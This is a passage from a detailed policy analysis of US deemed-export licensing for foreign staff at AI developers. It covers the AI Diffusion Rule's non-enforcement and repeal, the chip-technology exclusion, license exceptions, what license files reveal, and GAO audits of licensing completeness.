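The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Companies had until May 15 to comply, and until January 15, 2026 to meet the security guidelines for storing weights. BIS wanted to give them time to study the rule and comment on it.

The Trump administration took office in the meantime. Two or three days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule (the webpage is dated May 13 and the linked PDF May 12). According to GAO, the department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation and maintain its global dominance. The press release also said that the rule would have severely harmed industry and American interests.

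The Biden and Trump administrations both said they wanted to protect the American lead in AI. BIS under Biden thought this called for a worldwide license requirement, with exceptions for trusted companies and countries, because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The Commerce Department under Trump thought the worldwide requirement itself threatened the American lead.

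In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and that it planned to repeal it later. The rule, and ECCN 4E091 with it, therefore remained on the books. It had been in effect since January, and May 15 was only the date for compliance. Many people believe that the rule and the ECCN disappeared in May, and some law firms wrote as much at the time. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS had "rescinded" the rule, which "was to go into effect on May 15".

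The press release made this mistake easy because its webpage version says that the department "announced" a rescission, while the PDF says it "initiated" one. "Initiated" was more accurate, since BIS had to issue another rule to remove the original from the regulations, and it took 18 months to do so. The department sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March.

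### The GAO decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announced rescission was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to overturn the rule.

The Commerce Department replied that the press release only started a process and wasn't a final decision. It said the AI Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was complete. GAO considered the planned rescission separately from the refusal to enforce the rule in its decision of May 12, 2026.

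GAO agreed that the rescission wasn't final, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final. The department had given its officials a definite instruction that applied to everyone the rule regulated, and it hadn't asked for comments or identified any later step that might change that instruction. The non-enforcement policy was therefore itself a rule, and the department should have submitted it to Congress.

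The department had also argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. It cited earlier GAO decisions, including one about a Justice Department memorandum that called for prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO had found that the memorandum didn't change anyone's legal rights or obligations, because the immigration laws stayed the same and Justice only shifted its resources. In this case, GAO thought the department had set aside a whole body of requirements. It cited the department's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace" as evidence of real effects on companies.

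GAO decided only whether the policy had to be submitted to Congress, and it did not order the department to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its decision does confirm that ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations a year after many people thought it had been removed.

Because BIS had promised not to enforce the license requirement, a developer could have ignored it, while a more cautious one could have applied for licenses anyway in case a later administration withdrew the promise. This choice could matter for interns and outside advisers, but not for most permanent staff, because the rule required licenses only for the few to whom the anti-terrorism control applied. Since BIS wasn't enforcing the rule, the absence of a license for an intern or outside adviser in 2025 or 2026 is very weak evidence that they had no access to the weights.

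### Removal in November 2026

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same rule that restricted remote access to advanced chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the earlier rule and described the repeal as formalizing the rescission announced in May 2025. The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and replaced the worldwide license requirement for chips with requirements for particular countries.

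According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the AI Diffusion Rule's license exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment, as well as its worldwide application of American controls to certain foreign-made chips. BIS removed several other license exceptions and ECCN 4E091.

BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027, but the removal of ECCN 4E091 is already in force. Foreign interns and outside advisers at American developers are no longer subject to the license requirement under § 742.6(a)(13), which was not being enforced. Any license requirement for a foreign employee's work on a model must now come from a control on something other than the weights themselves, such as the technology for the chips that run the model.

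## Which AI work needs a deemed-export license now

Now that BIS has removed ECCN 4E091, whether a developer needs a license for a foreign employee depends on what else that person sees at work, such as training code, chip designs, server manuals and security software. A Chinese citizen on a work visa can see most of this without a license, because some of it isn't on the Commerce Control List and BIS has deliberately excluded other parts from deemed-export licensing.

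Code and methods for training language models are the easiest case, because the Commerce Control List has no general entry for them. Unpublished training code is therefore usually EAR99, and a company can usually share EAR99 technology with a Chinese employee without a license. A researcher who works on pre-training may know as much as anyone about how the company builds its models, but will probably never appear in licensing records.

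### The exclusion for advanced chips and chipmaking tools

AI developers also work with controlled hardware, and some design their own chips. Section 742.6(a)(6) of the regulations contains the license requirements that BIS introduced in October 2022 for advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, certain chipmaking equipment, and related technology and software. Since October 7, 2022, BIS has excluded releases to foreign nationals inside the United States from these requirements. The June 2026 text of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, says they "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports".

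An American developer designing its own training chip would need a license to send the design to an engineer in Shanghai, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. If the same engineer moves to California on a work visa, the company can show them the whole design without a license. This holds whether the engineer is a permanent employee, a contractor or an intern, and whether the company is American or Chinese. The carve-out for model weights under ECCN 4E091 was narrower, covering only permanent regular employees of companies based in listed destinations.

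As with the carve-out for weights, the exclusion doesn't lift the anti-terrorism controls on the same technology. According to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), companies therefore still needed a license for nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria. An Iranian chip designer could have a license file while a Chinese colleague working on the same chip has none. If the Chinese colleague emails the design to Shanghai, however, that is an ordinary export and needs a license.

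The November 2026 rule on remote access amended the part of § 742.6(a)(6) that deals with advanced chips. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change to the deemed-export exclusion, so the exclusion very likely still applies. The exclusion now matters to more people because the rule's new license requirements for Brazil and four other countries also cover related technology. Without it, a developer might need a license to show its chip designs to a Brazilian engineer.

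Under the 2022 FAQs, BIS doesn't require a new license for technology a person lawfully received before the rules changed, because they already know it. The company needs authorization only to show them different technology, even if it falls under the same ECCN. If BIS ended the exclusion in 2027, a Chinese engineer who had worked on a chip since 2023 could presumably go on using what they knew. Their first license would cover only new material, and an outsider could easily mistake its date for the start of their access.

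### The inspector general's objections

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General came across the exclusion while auditing BIS's response to "Military-Civilian Fusion," China's strategy to remove barriers between its civilian technology sector and its military. In an October 2023 alert, the office warned that the exclusion could let controlled technology reach China. It acknowledged that BIS had deliberated with the National Security Council and obtained clearance from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before making the decision.

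The office was worried because BIS said it relied in part on companies' own processes, instead of licenses, to track which foreign nationals had access. BIS thought companies had good reason to be careful, because a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution, but it didn't assess whether their processes worked. The office asked BIS to consider a plan for reducing the risk.

Three weeks later, BIS asked for public comments on the exclusion in two rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) for advanced chips and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) for chipmaking tools. According to the inspector general's final audit report, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), most commenters supported the exclusion because they thought licensing would make it harder to recruit skilled workers, force companies to remove experienced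 employees and disrupt their planning. BIS kept the exclusion and told the inspector general's office that it didn't intend to write a mitigation plan at that time, partly because of these comments.

The office wasn't persuaded. BIS had asked the public whether to keep the exclusion, but not whether to address the remaining risk. A commenter could easily oppose individual licenses and still accept, for example, occasional government inspections of companies' access controls.

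The auditors also reviewed a sample of 76 of the 17,801 licenses for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that none of the approvals violated the regulations. They gave their estimate a margin of error of zero, which seems too confident. If 3 percent of all the approvals had been improper, a simple random sample of 76 would still have had about a one in ten chance of containing none of them. The sample is also evidence only about how BIS treats applicants, and because of the exclusion, most employers of Chinese chip engineers have no reason to apply.

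In its comments on the draft, BIS pointed out that a Chinese citizen on a work visa has already been through a security and background check, including a screening program that looks for people who might transfer controlled technology illegally. It also described companies' safeguards, such as access limits, employee vetting and non-disclosure agreements, and noted that a deemed-export license doesn't prevent someone from illegally sending the technology to China afterward.

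All of this may be true, but the office replied that BIS could not be sure the companies' controls were in place and working. Senior BIS officials had confirmed that there was no program to assess them. The office thought assessments would discourage violations, and that without them companies might let their controls weaken.

In August 2024, BIS agreed with the recommendation to take proactive steps and promised more outreach to companies. The concession was limited because BIS was already running workshops and seminars for the semiconductor industry. Outreach can teach a company the rules, but BIS won't learn from a seminar whether a particular company knows who has opened its chip designs. The office asked for an action plan with measurable steps within 60 days of its September 23 report.

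BIS doesn't seem to have changed its position on the exclusion since then. In December 2024, it introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and again excluded deemed exports of the related technology. The main exclusion was still in the regulations in June 2026.

### Older controls on chips, computers and encryption

The exclusion lifts only the requirements in § 742.6(a)(6). BIS also controls some chip, computer and encryption technology for national security reasons, mostly under much older entries, and those controls still apply to deemed exports.

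ECCN 3E002 is the export classification most likely to apply to a chip designer's work. It covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores, including some with vector units, which perform the same calculation on several numbers at once. A company generally needs a license to release this technology to a Chinese citizen.

However, 3E002 applies only to technology that 3E001 doesn't already cover, and BIS put the technology for advanced AI chips under 3E001. A Chinese designer may therefore need a license to work on a fairly ordinary processor core but not on an AI chip powerful enough to fall under the 2022 controls. This seems backwards. A cautious company might apply for a license for the AI chip anyway, particularly if it uses the same core in both products.

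The main technology entry for computers is ECCN 4E001. It can cover technology for using a controlled computer as well as for building one, but BIS counts information as "use" technology only if it covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together. A data-center technician with instructions for installing servers and replacing failed parts usually doesn't receive information on all six. Technology for the most advanced AI servers also falls under the § 742.6(a)(6) exclusion.

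Security engineers may work with encryption source code (ECCN 5D002) and encryption technology (ECCN 5E002). An engineer who builds the system that encrypts stored model weights could easily see both. Under the Country Chart, this access would require a license for Chinese citizens and most other foreign nationals, but a license exception usually applies.

### Exceptions that take the place of a license

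License Exception ENC lets an American company release encryption technology and source code to its foreign employees, contractors and interns without asking BIS first. The release must be for internal use, which includes developing new products. The exception covers Chinese citizens but not nationals of a few heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and North Korea. A developer can therefore have a Chinese engineer work on the encryption that protects its model weights without generating a license file on that engineer.

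Exception TSR, for "technology and software under restriction", covers technology that BIS controls only for national security reasons, if the ECCN allows it and the person's country is in Country Group B, which includes India but not China. If a developer hires an Indian citizen to work on a processor core under 3E002, the engineer can begin after signing a written assurance not to pass on the technology, which the company keeps. A Chinese citizen in the same job would need an individual license.

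A third exception, APP, covers some computers and computer technology, with limits that vary by country. To use any of these exceptions, a company has to check the person's nationality and the exception's conditions, but it doesn't file an application, and no government official decides whether that person should have access.

### The September 2024 rule on quantum and chip technology

In September 2024, BIS took a different approach with new controls on technology for quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors, among other things. In a gate-all-around transistor, the part that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel the current flows through. Chipmakers use this design in their most advanced chips. The controls apply worldwide, but under § 742.6(a)(10) the treatment of a foreign employee depends on where the person comes from and when the employer hired them.

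BIS included a grandfather clause so that companies wouldn't lose people they already employed. It lets a company subject to the controls keep releasing the technology, including future versions of it, to anyone who was already an employee or contractor on September 6, 2024. The person can't be on one of BIS's lists of prohibited parties, but they don't need to be a permanent employee or to have worked there for any minimum time.

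The clause has an exception for gate-all-around technology (ECCN 3E905) if the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5. Group D:1 consists of countries that BIS restricts for national security reasons, including China and Russia. For existing staff from either group, BIS issued a general license, which lets any company that meets its terms release the technology without an individual application. The license comes with reporting requirements, according to a flowchart of the rule by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024).

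People hired after September 6, 2024 have no grandfather protection. If they come from outside Groups D:1 and D:5, a separate exclusion covers most of the technology in the rule. If they come from China, the company needs an individual license, and BIS reviews applications for D:1 and D:5 destinations under a presumption of denial. The table shows how this works for employees on work visas in the United States:

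| Employee | Gate-all-around technology | Quantum technology |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen hired in 2023 | No license | No license |
| British citizen hired in 2025 | No license | No license |
| Chinese citizen hired in 2023 | General license, with reporting | No license |
| Chinese citizen hired in 2025 | Individual license, presumption of denial | Individual license, presumption of denial |

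BIS seems to have been unsure how to handle quantum deemed exports. It invited comments until November 5, 2024 on whether to use a different licensing policy or different procedures for them.

Most AI developers have little to do with this technology, although one that designs its own chips for the newest manufacturing processes may receive some of it from the manufacturer. The rule is more interesting as a model, because its general license lets BIS receive reports related to releases to existing Chinese staff without approving each person. Such a report is weaker evidence than a license, since the government hasn't approved the individual's access. But it gives BIS some information from companies, which the exclusion for AI chips doesn't.

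### Who would have a license file

To tell whether a developer needs deemed-export licenses, an outsider has to know what work particular people do there. The table below assumes that each person is a Chinese citizen who works in California on a work visa and has no other citizenship or permanent residency. It also assumes that the company follows the rules and that the November 2026 rule left the exclusion in place.

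| Job | Technology the person sees | Would a license file exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Training code, unpublished methods, model weights | Probably not, because none of this is generally on the control list |
| Chip designer working on an advanced AI chip | Designs for the chip | Usually not, because of the § 742.6(a)(6) exclusion |
| Chip designer working on a processor core under 3E002 | Designs for the core | Yes |
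| Chip designer working with gate-all-around technology | Technology for developing or making such chips | Yes if hired after September 6, 2024; otherwise the general license applies |
| Security engineer | Encryption source code and technology | Usually not, because of exception ENC |
| Data-center technician | Instructions for installing and maintaining servers | Usually not |

"Yes" in the table means that the company would have to apply for a license before giving the person access. BIS might refuse, and a company that expects a refusal may not apply and could assign the work to someone else. A Chinese designer with no license for gate-all-around technology may therefore have no access to it. For the pretraining researcher, the lack of a license is almost no evidence of whether they have access.

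Licensing records also leave out the people an outsider would most want to know about, such as the researchers who train the model. A license for a processor core shows that the government considered one engineer's access to one kind of chip technology, but that engineer may have no access to the model's weights.

### Should developers need licenses for foreign staff?

The best argument for licensing is that often nobody outside the company now vets its foreign employees. A developer might have hundreds of them who could copy its weights or explain its training methods to a competitor. The company may vet them well, but it also wants to hire quickly and keep its best researchers, so it has some reason to overlook problems. An official who reviews a license application doesn't have that conflict and may have intelligence that the company lacks.

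Visa screening doesn't completely replace license review. It happens before someone enters the country, when officials may have only a rough idea of what the person will work on. A Chinese student who arrives to study mathematics might join an AI developer years later and get access to its weights. A license application would come at a more useful time and could describe the actual job.

The argument against licensing is mostly about talent. BIS and the agencies that reviewed the 2022 controls concluded that access to foreign talent does more for national security than licensing would. They thought licensing could weaken American companies' technological leadership. The Export Control Reform Act treats that leadership as a national security interest and requires the government to consider how controls affect it. Licensing could also cause AI developers to lose researchers to competitors abroad.

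Licensing is also a fairly crude way to find people who would steal technology. It wouldn't apply to American citizens or green-card holders, who can copy a file just as easily, and most of the foreign researchers it did cover would presumably never steal anything. BIS is right that a person with a license can still break the law, but that objection would rule out almost any kind of vetting. Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how many risky people officials would identify and how much harm it would do to delay or lose the other researchers. BIS and the inspector general's office have given no figures for either.

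The effect of a license requirement depends a lot on how BIS would handle the applications. Much of the advanced chip technology is under a presumption of denial, so requiring licenses for Chinese staff would come close to banning them from the work, and commenters had good reason to fear losing experienced employees. If BIS reviewed each person individually and expected to approve most of them, the requirement would do much less harm, although it would still cause delays.

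The inspector general's office wanted BIS to reduce the risk without ending the exclusion. BIS could, for example, inspect companies' access controls or require reports on foreign staff, as it did for gate-all-around technology. Inspections look like the better first step for AI developers because they would cover everyone with access, including American citizens, and wouldn't delay anyone's start date.

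Recent proposals in Congress have focused on other problems. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four export-control bills in August 2026, but none of them, as the news agency IANS described them in *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), would require licenses for foreign staff at AI developers. One would double the time limit for bringing export cases, from five years to ten. Another would have BIS review whether American affiliates of certain blacklisted foreign companies can get controlled products that their parents can't. A third would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, which might help if it ever decided to inspect companies' controls. The fourth would require annual reports on China's AI capabilities.

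BIS could introduce such a requirement without a new law. Section 742.6(a)(8) allows the Commerce Department, with the agreement of Defense and State, to put a technology that isn't on the control list into a temporary class, either because it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed an international control on the same technology. Any further extension requires a decision by the head of BIS.

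Unpublished methods for training the most capable models might qualify for the temporary class. Developers would then need licenses to explain those methods to foreign staff from most countries, unless BIS wrote another exclusion. BIS would also have to decide quickly how to treat the researchers who invented the methods.

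## What a deemed-export license file says about a person

Suppose an AI developer in California hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa to design a processor core, and the technology for the core falls under ECCN 3E002. This is one of the few jobs at an AI developer that should lead to a deemed-export license file. A typical file is precise about which technology the person may see but fairly vague about what the government checked, so it only partly supports the third premise, that such a file contains something definite about the person's access and vetting.

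### Checking whether the engineer needs a license

The developer has to know whether the engineer is a foreign person and, if so, which country counts for licensing. If that is unclear, the developer can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed Export FAQs*. BIS still posts this guide, which dates from before 2013.

The person's current employer can matter too. In one of the FAQs, an American company wants to discuss its technology with an Indian citizen on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted parties. The technology wouldn't normally need a license for India, but the company needs one here because BIS treats a release to the organization's employee as a release to the organization. If the person had left the organization for good, the ordinary rules would apply. By the same reasoning,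 an AI developer that hosts a visiting researcher from a listed Chinese university would probably need a license to show the researcher its training code, even though it can usually show the same code to its own Chinese staff without one.

Employers also have to be careful how they ask about citizenship. *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020), 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, bars discrimination in hiring, recruiting and firing because of national origin or, for protected individuals such as refugees, citizenship status. Export law doesn't excuse such discrimination, since the EAR restrict the release of technology and don't regulate hiring.

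The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers to run export checks only on people whose jobs involve export-controlled items, and to explain why they are asking. Employers should keep this check separate from Form I-9, which they use to verify that a new hire may work in the United States. Workers can choose which documents to show for the I-9, and some of those documents don't reveal citizenship.

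In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties over its export-compliance checks on workers. According to the Justice Department, the company had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. It had no export-control reason to ask for one, since permanent residents aren't foreign persons under the EAR. For nearly two years, it had also combined its export check with the I-9 process.

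Another employer, American CyberSystems, advertised a job involving controlled material to citizens and permanent residents only. The Justice Department found that this discriminated against refugees and people granted asylum, who could have seen the material without a license. In March 2026, the department closed an investigation into a Miami company that had made a similar mistake by describing "U.S. persons" incompletely, according to its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026*.

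A developer that follows this guidance may never run an export check on a pretraining researcher, because training code usually isn't on the control list. Its export-compliance staff might then have no record of the people who know most about its models.

### What the company submits

The developer applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) limits each application to one foreign person, and BIS returns any that name more. The older FAQs seem to allow several people on one application, so an outsider couldn't safely treat the number of old licenses as the number of people.

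The developer fills out the form much as it would for a foreign buyer. It lists the engineer as the "ultimate consignee," or final recipient, with a California address but China as the country. It also gives the ECCN and explains what the engineer will use the technology for. BIS doesn't accept "for research purposes" as an explanation. The form requires a dollar value, but $1 is enough, so deemed exports would barely show up in a measure of export licensing by value.

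The company gives most of the detail in a letter of explanation. It must give the engineer's passport and visa details, the exact address where they will receive the technology, and how they will receive it, such as through conversation or documents. It must also define the limits of the technology, describe the engineer's work and colleagues, and explain how the company expects to benefit. For the processor core, the company might write that the engineer will design the vector unit with a team of eight in one building and won't work on the rest of the chip.

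The résumé covers much more than most employers ask for: the engineer's place of birth, every foreign citizenship and permanent residency, any family or property in the United States, publications, and military service, even if compulsory. A British citizen who later became a Russian citizen needs a license as a Russian, but their file would list both citizenships. The company also has to explain any gaps in education or employment. BIS uses this information to assess the risk that someone will divert the technology.

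The company doesn't have to describe work that needs no license. If the engineer designs the processor core under a license and also has full access to the model weights, the file could mention only the core.

### The technology control plan

The developer also uploads a technology control plan, which has to explain how the company will keep the licensed technology from foreign persons who aren't authorized to receive it. The FAQs list six elements that BIS looks for in the plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

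The developer might keep the processor core's design files in a separate repository that only named accounts can open. The team might hold its design reviews in a room with badge access, and a manager might check the list of accounts every three months. The engineer would have access to this repository but not to the one for another controlled chip.

A security researcher could learn a lot from a plan like this about how the company protects its chip designs. But the company can include measures that it only "intends to implement," so the plan doesn't prove that the separate repository exists. The plan also needn't cover anything outside the license, so a developer could have an excellent plan for one processor core while hundreds of its employees can copy its model weights.

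### How the government reviews the application

Under *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, BIS must take a first step within nine days of registering an application. It can ask for missing information, approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, or return it because the company doesn't need a license. Otherwise, it refers the application to other agencies, mainly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

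Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If an agency misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. An agency can also tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types of application. A license therefore doesn't prove that anyone at Defense, Energy or State looked at the engineer's résumé. If the agencies disagree, an interagency committee decides, and an agency that objects can appeal through two higher bodies and finally to the President.

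BIS considers the reliability of everyone involved and reviews any available intelligence. According to the Department of Commerce OIG, the licensing officer also validates names and addresses, confirms the ECCN and checks whether the recipient may receive the item. The officer considers any recommendation from BIS's enforcement staff, and a senior officer reviews the decision. The OIG found that the process leaves an audit trail, so BIS's records should show who recommended approval, though not necessarily how closely anyone examined the application.

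Most of these steps seem better suited to a shipment than to a person. A search of government lists might identify someone with a known connection to a weapons program, but it wouldn't catch an engineer whom a competitor in Shanghai had quietly offered a job.

BIS can investigate further through a pre-license check of the recipient's identity and reliability and the claims in the application. It completed 54 of these checks in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. Nearly all decisions therefore seem to be based on the documents and what the government already knows.

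BIS's policy is to approve a deemed-export application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the license conditions, but it also considers the licensing policy for the technology. If BIS intends to refuse, it notifies the company, which has 20 days to respond. BIS gives its specific reasons only as far as national security and foreign policy allow, so the company might never learn what worried the government about the foreign national.

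### How long the engineer waits

The government is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. BIS reported an average of 62 days in 2025 and 60 days in 2024. These figures cover all export licenses, and BIS doesn't give a separate average for deemed exports.

Companies describe much longer waits. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, surveyed exporters in early 2026 and received 31 substantive responses. Fifty-six percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and some complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026), a survey of 31 companies for the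 US-China Business Council, found that 35 percent of those answering the relevant question cited delays in deemed-export licenses. Companies also complained of unjustified rejections and trouble recruiting foreign staff.

Both surveys are small, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. About two-thirds of the CSIS respondents were in the semiconductor industry, where applications may be unusually difficult. But BIS's average covers only applications that BIS has processed, so one that has been pending for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

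The engineer can't see the controlled design while the application is pending. The developer may give them other work or give the job to someone else. So a file can exist for months or years on a person who has never had permission to see the technology it covers.

### Conditions and expiry

A license usually lasts four years, but a standard rider on deemed-export licenses makes the approval valid only while the engineer has a valid visa and authorization to work in the United States. If BIS issues the license in March 2027 and the engineer loses their work authorization in 2028, the developer can no longer rely on the license, even though its expiry date is March 2031.

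Under the standard conditions, the engineer certifies in writing that they understand the terms and will get any authorization the EAR require before passing on the technology. The developer must have procedures that limit the engineer's access to what the license allows, and must give BIS a copy of those procedures on request. BIS can add other conditions, and it can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice.

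Once a year, the developer also has to tell BIS whether the engineer's immigration or employment status has changed. If the engineer has left, the developer gives any reason it knows, including whether the engineer has gone to another company or left the country. The annual reports stop if the engineer gets a green card.

These reports could help establish when someone stopped working at a company. They reveal much less about access, because the standard condition doesn't require companies to report whether the engineer has opened the design files or still has permission to open them. According to the guidelines, companies often report "no change" when a document has expired. This creates more follow-up work for the company and BIS and could lead to a violation of the license conditions.

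### What the company must keep

As of June 2026, BIS's *Part 762* required companies to keep export records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known reexport and the end of the transaction. If the developer last releases the technology to the engineer in June 2029, the transaction ends then and nobody sends the technology elsewhere, the developer has to keep the records until June 2034. The November 2026 rule on remote access also amended Part 762, probably in part to remove references to license exceptions that BIS had abolished.

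The records include notes, correspondence, contracts and notices that BIS has denied or returned an application. The company has to keep the license even if it never used it, but it doesn't have to keep its own copies of documents it submitted through SNAP-R. BIS officials can ask to inspect and copy the records, and can issue a subpoena if the company refuses.

The general list of records doesn't mention logs of who opened a file. If the developer's servers produce such logs, the developer probably has to keep the entries that concern licensed technology, because the list ends with a broad category for other records of exports. But Part 762 mostly requires companies to keep the records they make or obtain, not to create new ones. The developer's logs, if it has any, are likely to be the best evidence of what the engineer actually saw.

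### Four meanings of "cleared"

An AI developer could truthfully announce that all its foreign staff are "cleared" and mean any of four things. It may have licenses to release technology to them, or they may have passed the employer's own background check. They may also hold security clearances, which the government grants to people who need classified information, or just have working access, meaning their accounts can open the files.

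Only US citizens qualify for a security clearance. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a non-citizen can instead receive a Limited Access Authorization, which allows access to classified information up to the Secret level for one program or project. The government cancels it when the work ends. The authorization doesn't apply to a company's unclassified model weights.

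A person can be cleared in any one of these ways without the others:

| Person | Deemed-export license | Employer's background check | Security clearance | Working access to controlled designs or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip engineer whose employer relied on their résumé, then canceled the project before they started | Yes | No | No | No |
| Norwegian marketing manager who passed the company's standard check | No | Yes | No | No |
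| American adviser with a clearance from a second job at a defense contractor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese pretraining researcher at a startup that doesn't check its staff | No | No | No | Yes |

The government will have investigated the American adviser before granting the clearance, but the developer hasn't done so itself. Visa officials will have screened the two Chinese employees. An outsider can't learn from either kind of screening whether the developer has given someone access to its weights.

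Of the four people in the table, only the pretraining researcher could copy the weights now, and they have no license, employer check or clearance. If the developer later ran a background check, it might learn something useful about the risk, but the check wouldn't create a license file.

### What a granted license proves

An outsider who somehow obtained the engineer's license could be fairly confident that the developer had asked to release the processor-core technology to this person and that the government had reviewed and approved the request. The application and letter would show the limits of that permission. Unless a condition narrows it further, the license covers the technology, use and parties that the developer described, so it wouldn't authorize the engineer to work on a different controlled chip.

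This is better evidence than the company's word alone, but BIS still relies partly on the company's statements when it decides to grant a license. If the company made a false or misleading statement or concealed an important fact, the license is void from the date of issue, so an outsider could be looking at a genuine license that never authorized anything.

A license also doesn't prove that the engineer received the technology. They might have turned down the job, or the developer might have dropped the project. If they started work, the license wouldn't show whether the developer kept their access within the license's limits or closed their account when they moved to another team.

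A person can also receive technology under a license that doesn't name them. If BIS authorizes a release to a company, the license also covers that company's permanent and regular foreign employees at the authorized site, unless a condition excludes them or BIS has barred them individually. For example, if the developer gets a license to share its processor design with a foreign design firm, the firm's permanent engineers from other countries could work on the design, but the license might name only the firm.

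## How complete the licensing records have proved

The fourth premise is that the files include every foreign national whose access required a license. BIS can't ensure this by itself, because a file exists only if the employer applies. An employer that doesn't know the rules, or ignores them, leaves no licensing record for an outsider to find.

GAO has audited deemed-export controls several times since 2002, partly by comparing licenses with visa records. It found far fewer licenses than foreign engineers, but most foreign engineers don't need a license. Nobody has worked out how many of those who do need one are missing from the records.

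### The licenses of 2001

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) analyzed the Commerce Department's licensing database for fiscal year 2001. The department approved 822 deemed-export applications that year and rejected three. It returned another 98 without a decision, usually because the applicant didn't need a license or had applied twice.

Chinese citizens accounted for 73 percent of the approved licenses. Russian citizens came next with 77 licenses, followed by Iranians with 19 and Indians with 11. Electronics was the most common technology, at 46 percent, and most of the rest involved telecommunications, information security or computers.

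In 2001 the department screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad to find employers that should have applied for licenses, and it referred 160 cases to its field offices. It couldn't give GAO's auditors complete information on what happened to those cases, although it identified three that led to warning letters.

The Commerce Department didn't screen people who were already in the country and changed their status to H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers such as software engineers. GAO counted at least 15,000 people from countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran, who made that change in 2001 to take jobs in science and technology. A company that hired a Chinese student straight from an American doctoral program could easily have escaped the screening.

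GAO's count of 15,000 workers does not measure violations, because a programmer can work for years on technology that needs no license. The Commerce Department objected that most H-1B workers never see controlled technology. It also objected that even fashion models can get the visa, but GAO had already excluded them and other nontechnical workers. GAO found better evidence of missing licenses on its company visits, where some company officials weren't fully aware that they might have to apply.

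GAO also found that the government knew little about what happened after it granted a license. Almost every license came with security conditions, such as a ban on helping to design computers above a certain performance level. The Defense Department said it would have opposed many applications without these conditions. But Commerce Department staff rarely visited companies to check that they were complying. Officials said their enforcement staff couldn't tell whether a chip's features were smaller than a license allowed, and couldn't monitor conversations between colleagues.

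GAO recommended that the department use all available immigration data to find people who might need licenses. It also called for a program to monitor license conditions, focusing on the riskiest cases.

### A million visas and three thousand licensed people

GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) compared H-1B visa approvals with deemed-export licenses for nationals of 13 countries of concern that the auditors chose. They counted about 1.05 million H-1B approvals for these nationals in computing, engineering, and the physical and life sciences in fiscal years 2004 to 2009. Over the same period, the Commerce Department approved deemed-export licenses covering 3,178 people from those countries, about 0.3 percent of the number of visa approvals.

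GAO kept the names of the countries classified, but it published the figures for each:

| Country | H-1B approvals | People covered by licenses | Approvals per licensed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148,998 | 2,184 | 68 |
| B | 818,468 | 444 | 1,843 |
| C | 14,300 | 314 | 46 |
| D | 5,772 | 188 | 31 |
| Other nine countries | 61,152 | 48 | 1,274 |

Country A is probably China, which had by far the most licenses in 2001, and country B is probably India, whose citizens receive most H-1B visas. If so, License Exception TSR could explain much of the gap without any violations, because it lets companies share a lot of controlled technology with Indian citizens without a license. The Commerce Department told GAO that such an exception was available for three of the 13 countries. Excluding country B raises the ratio of licensed people to visa approvals to about 1.2 percent.

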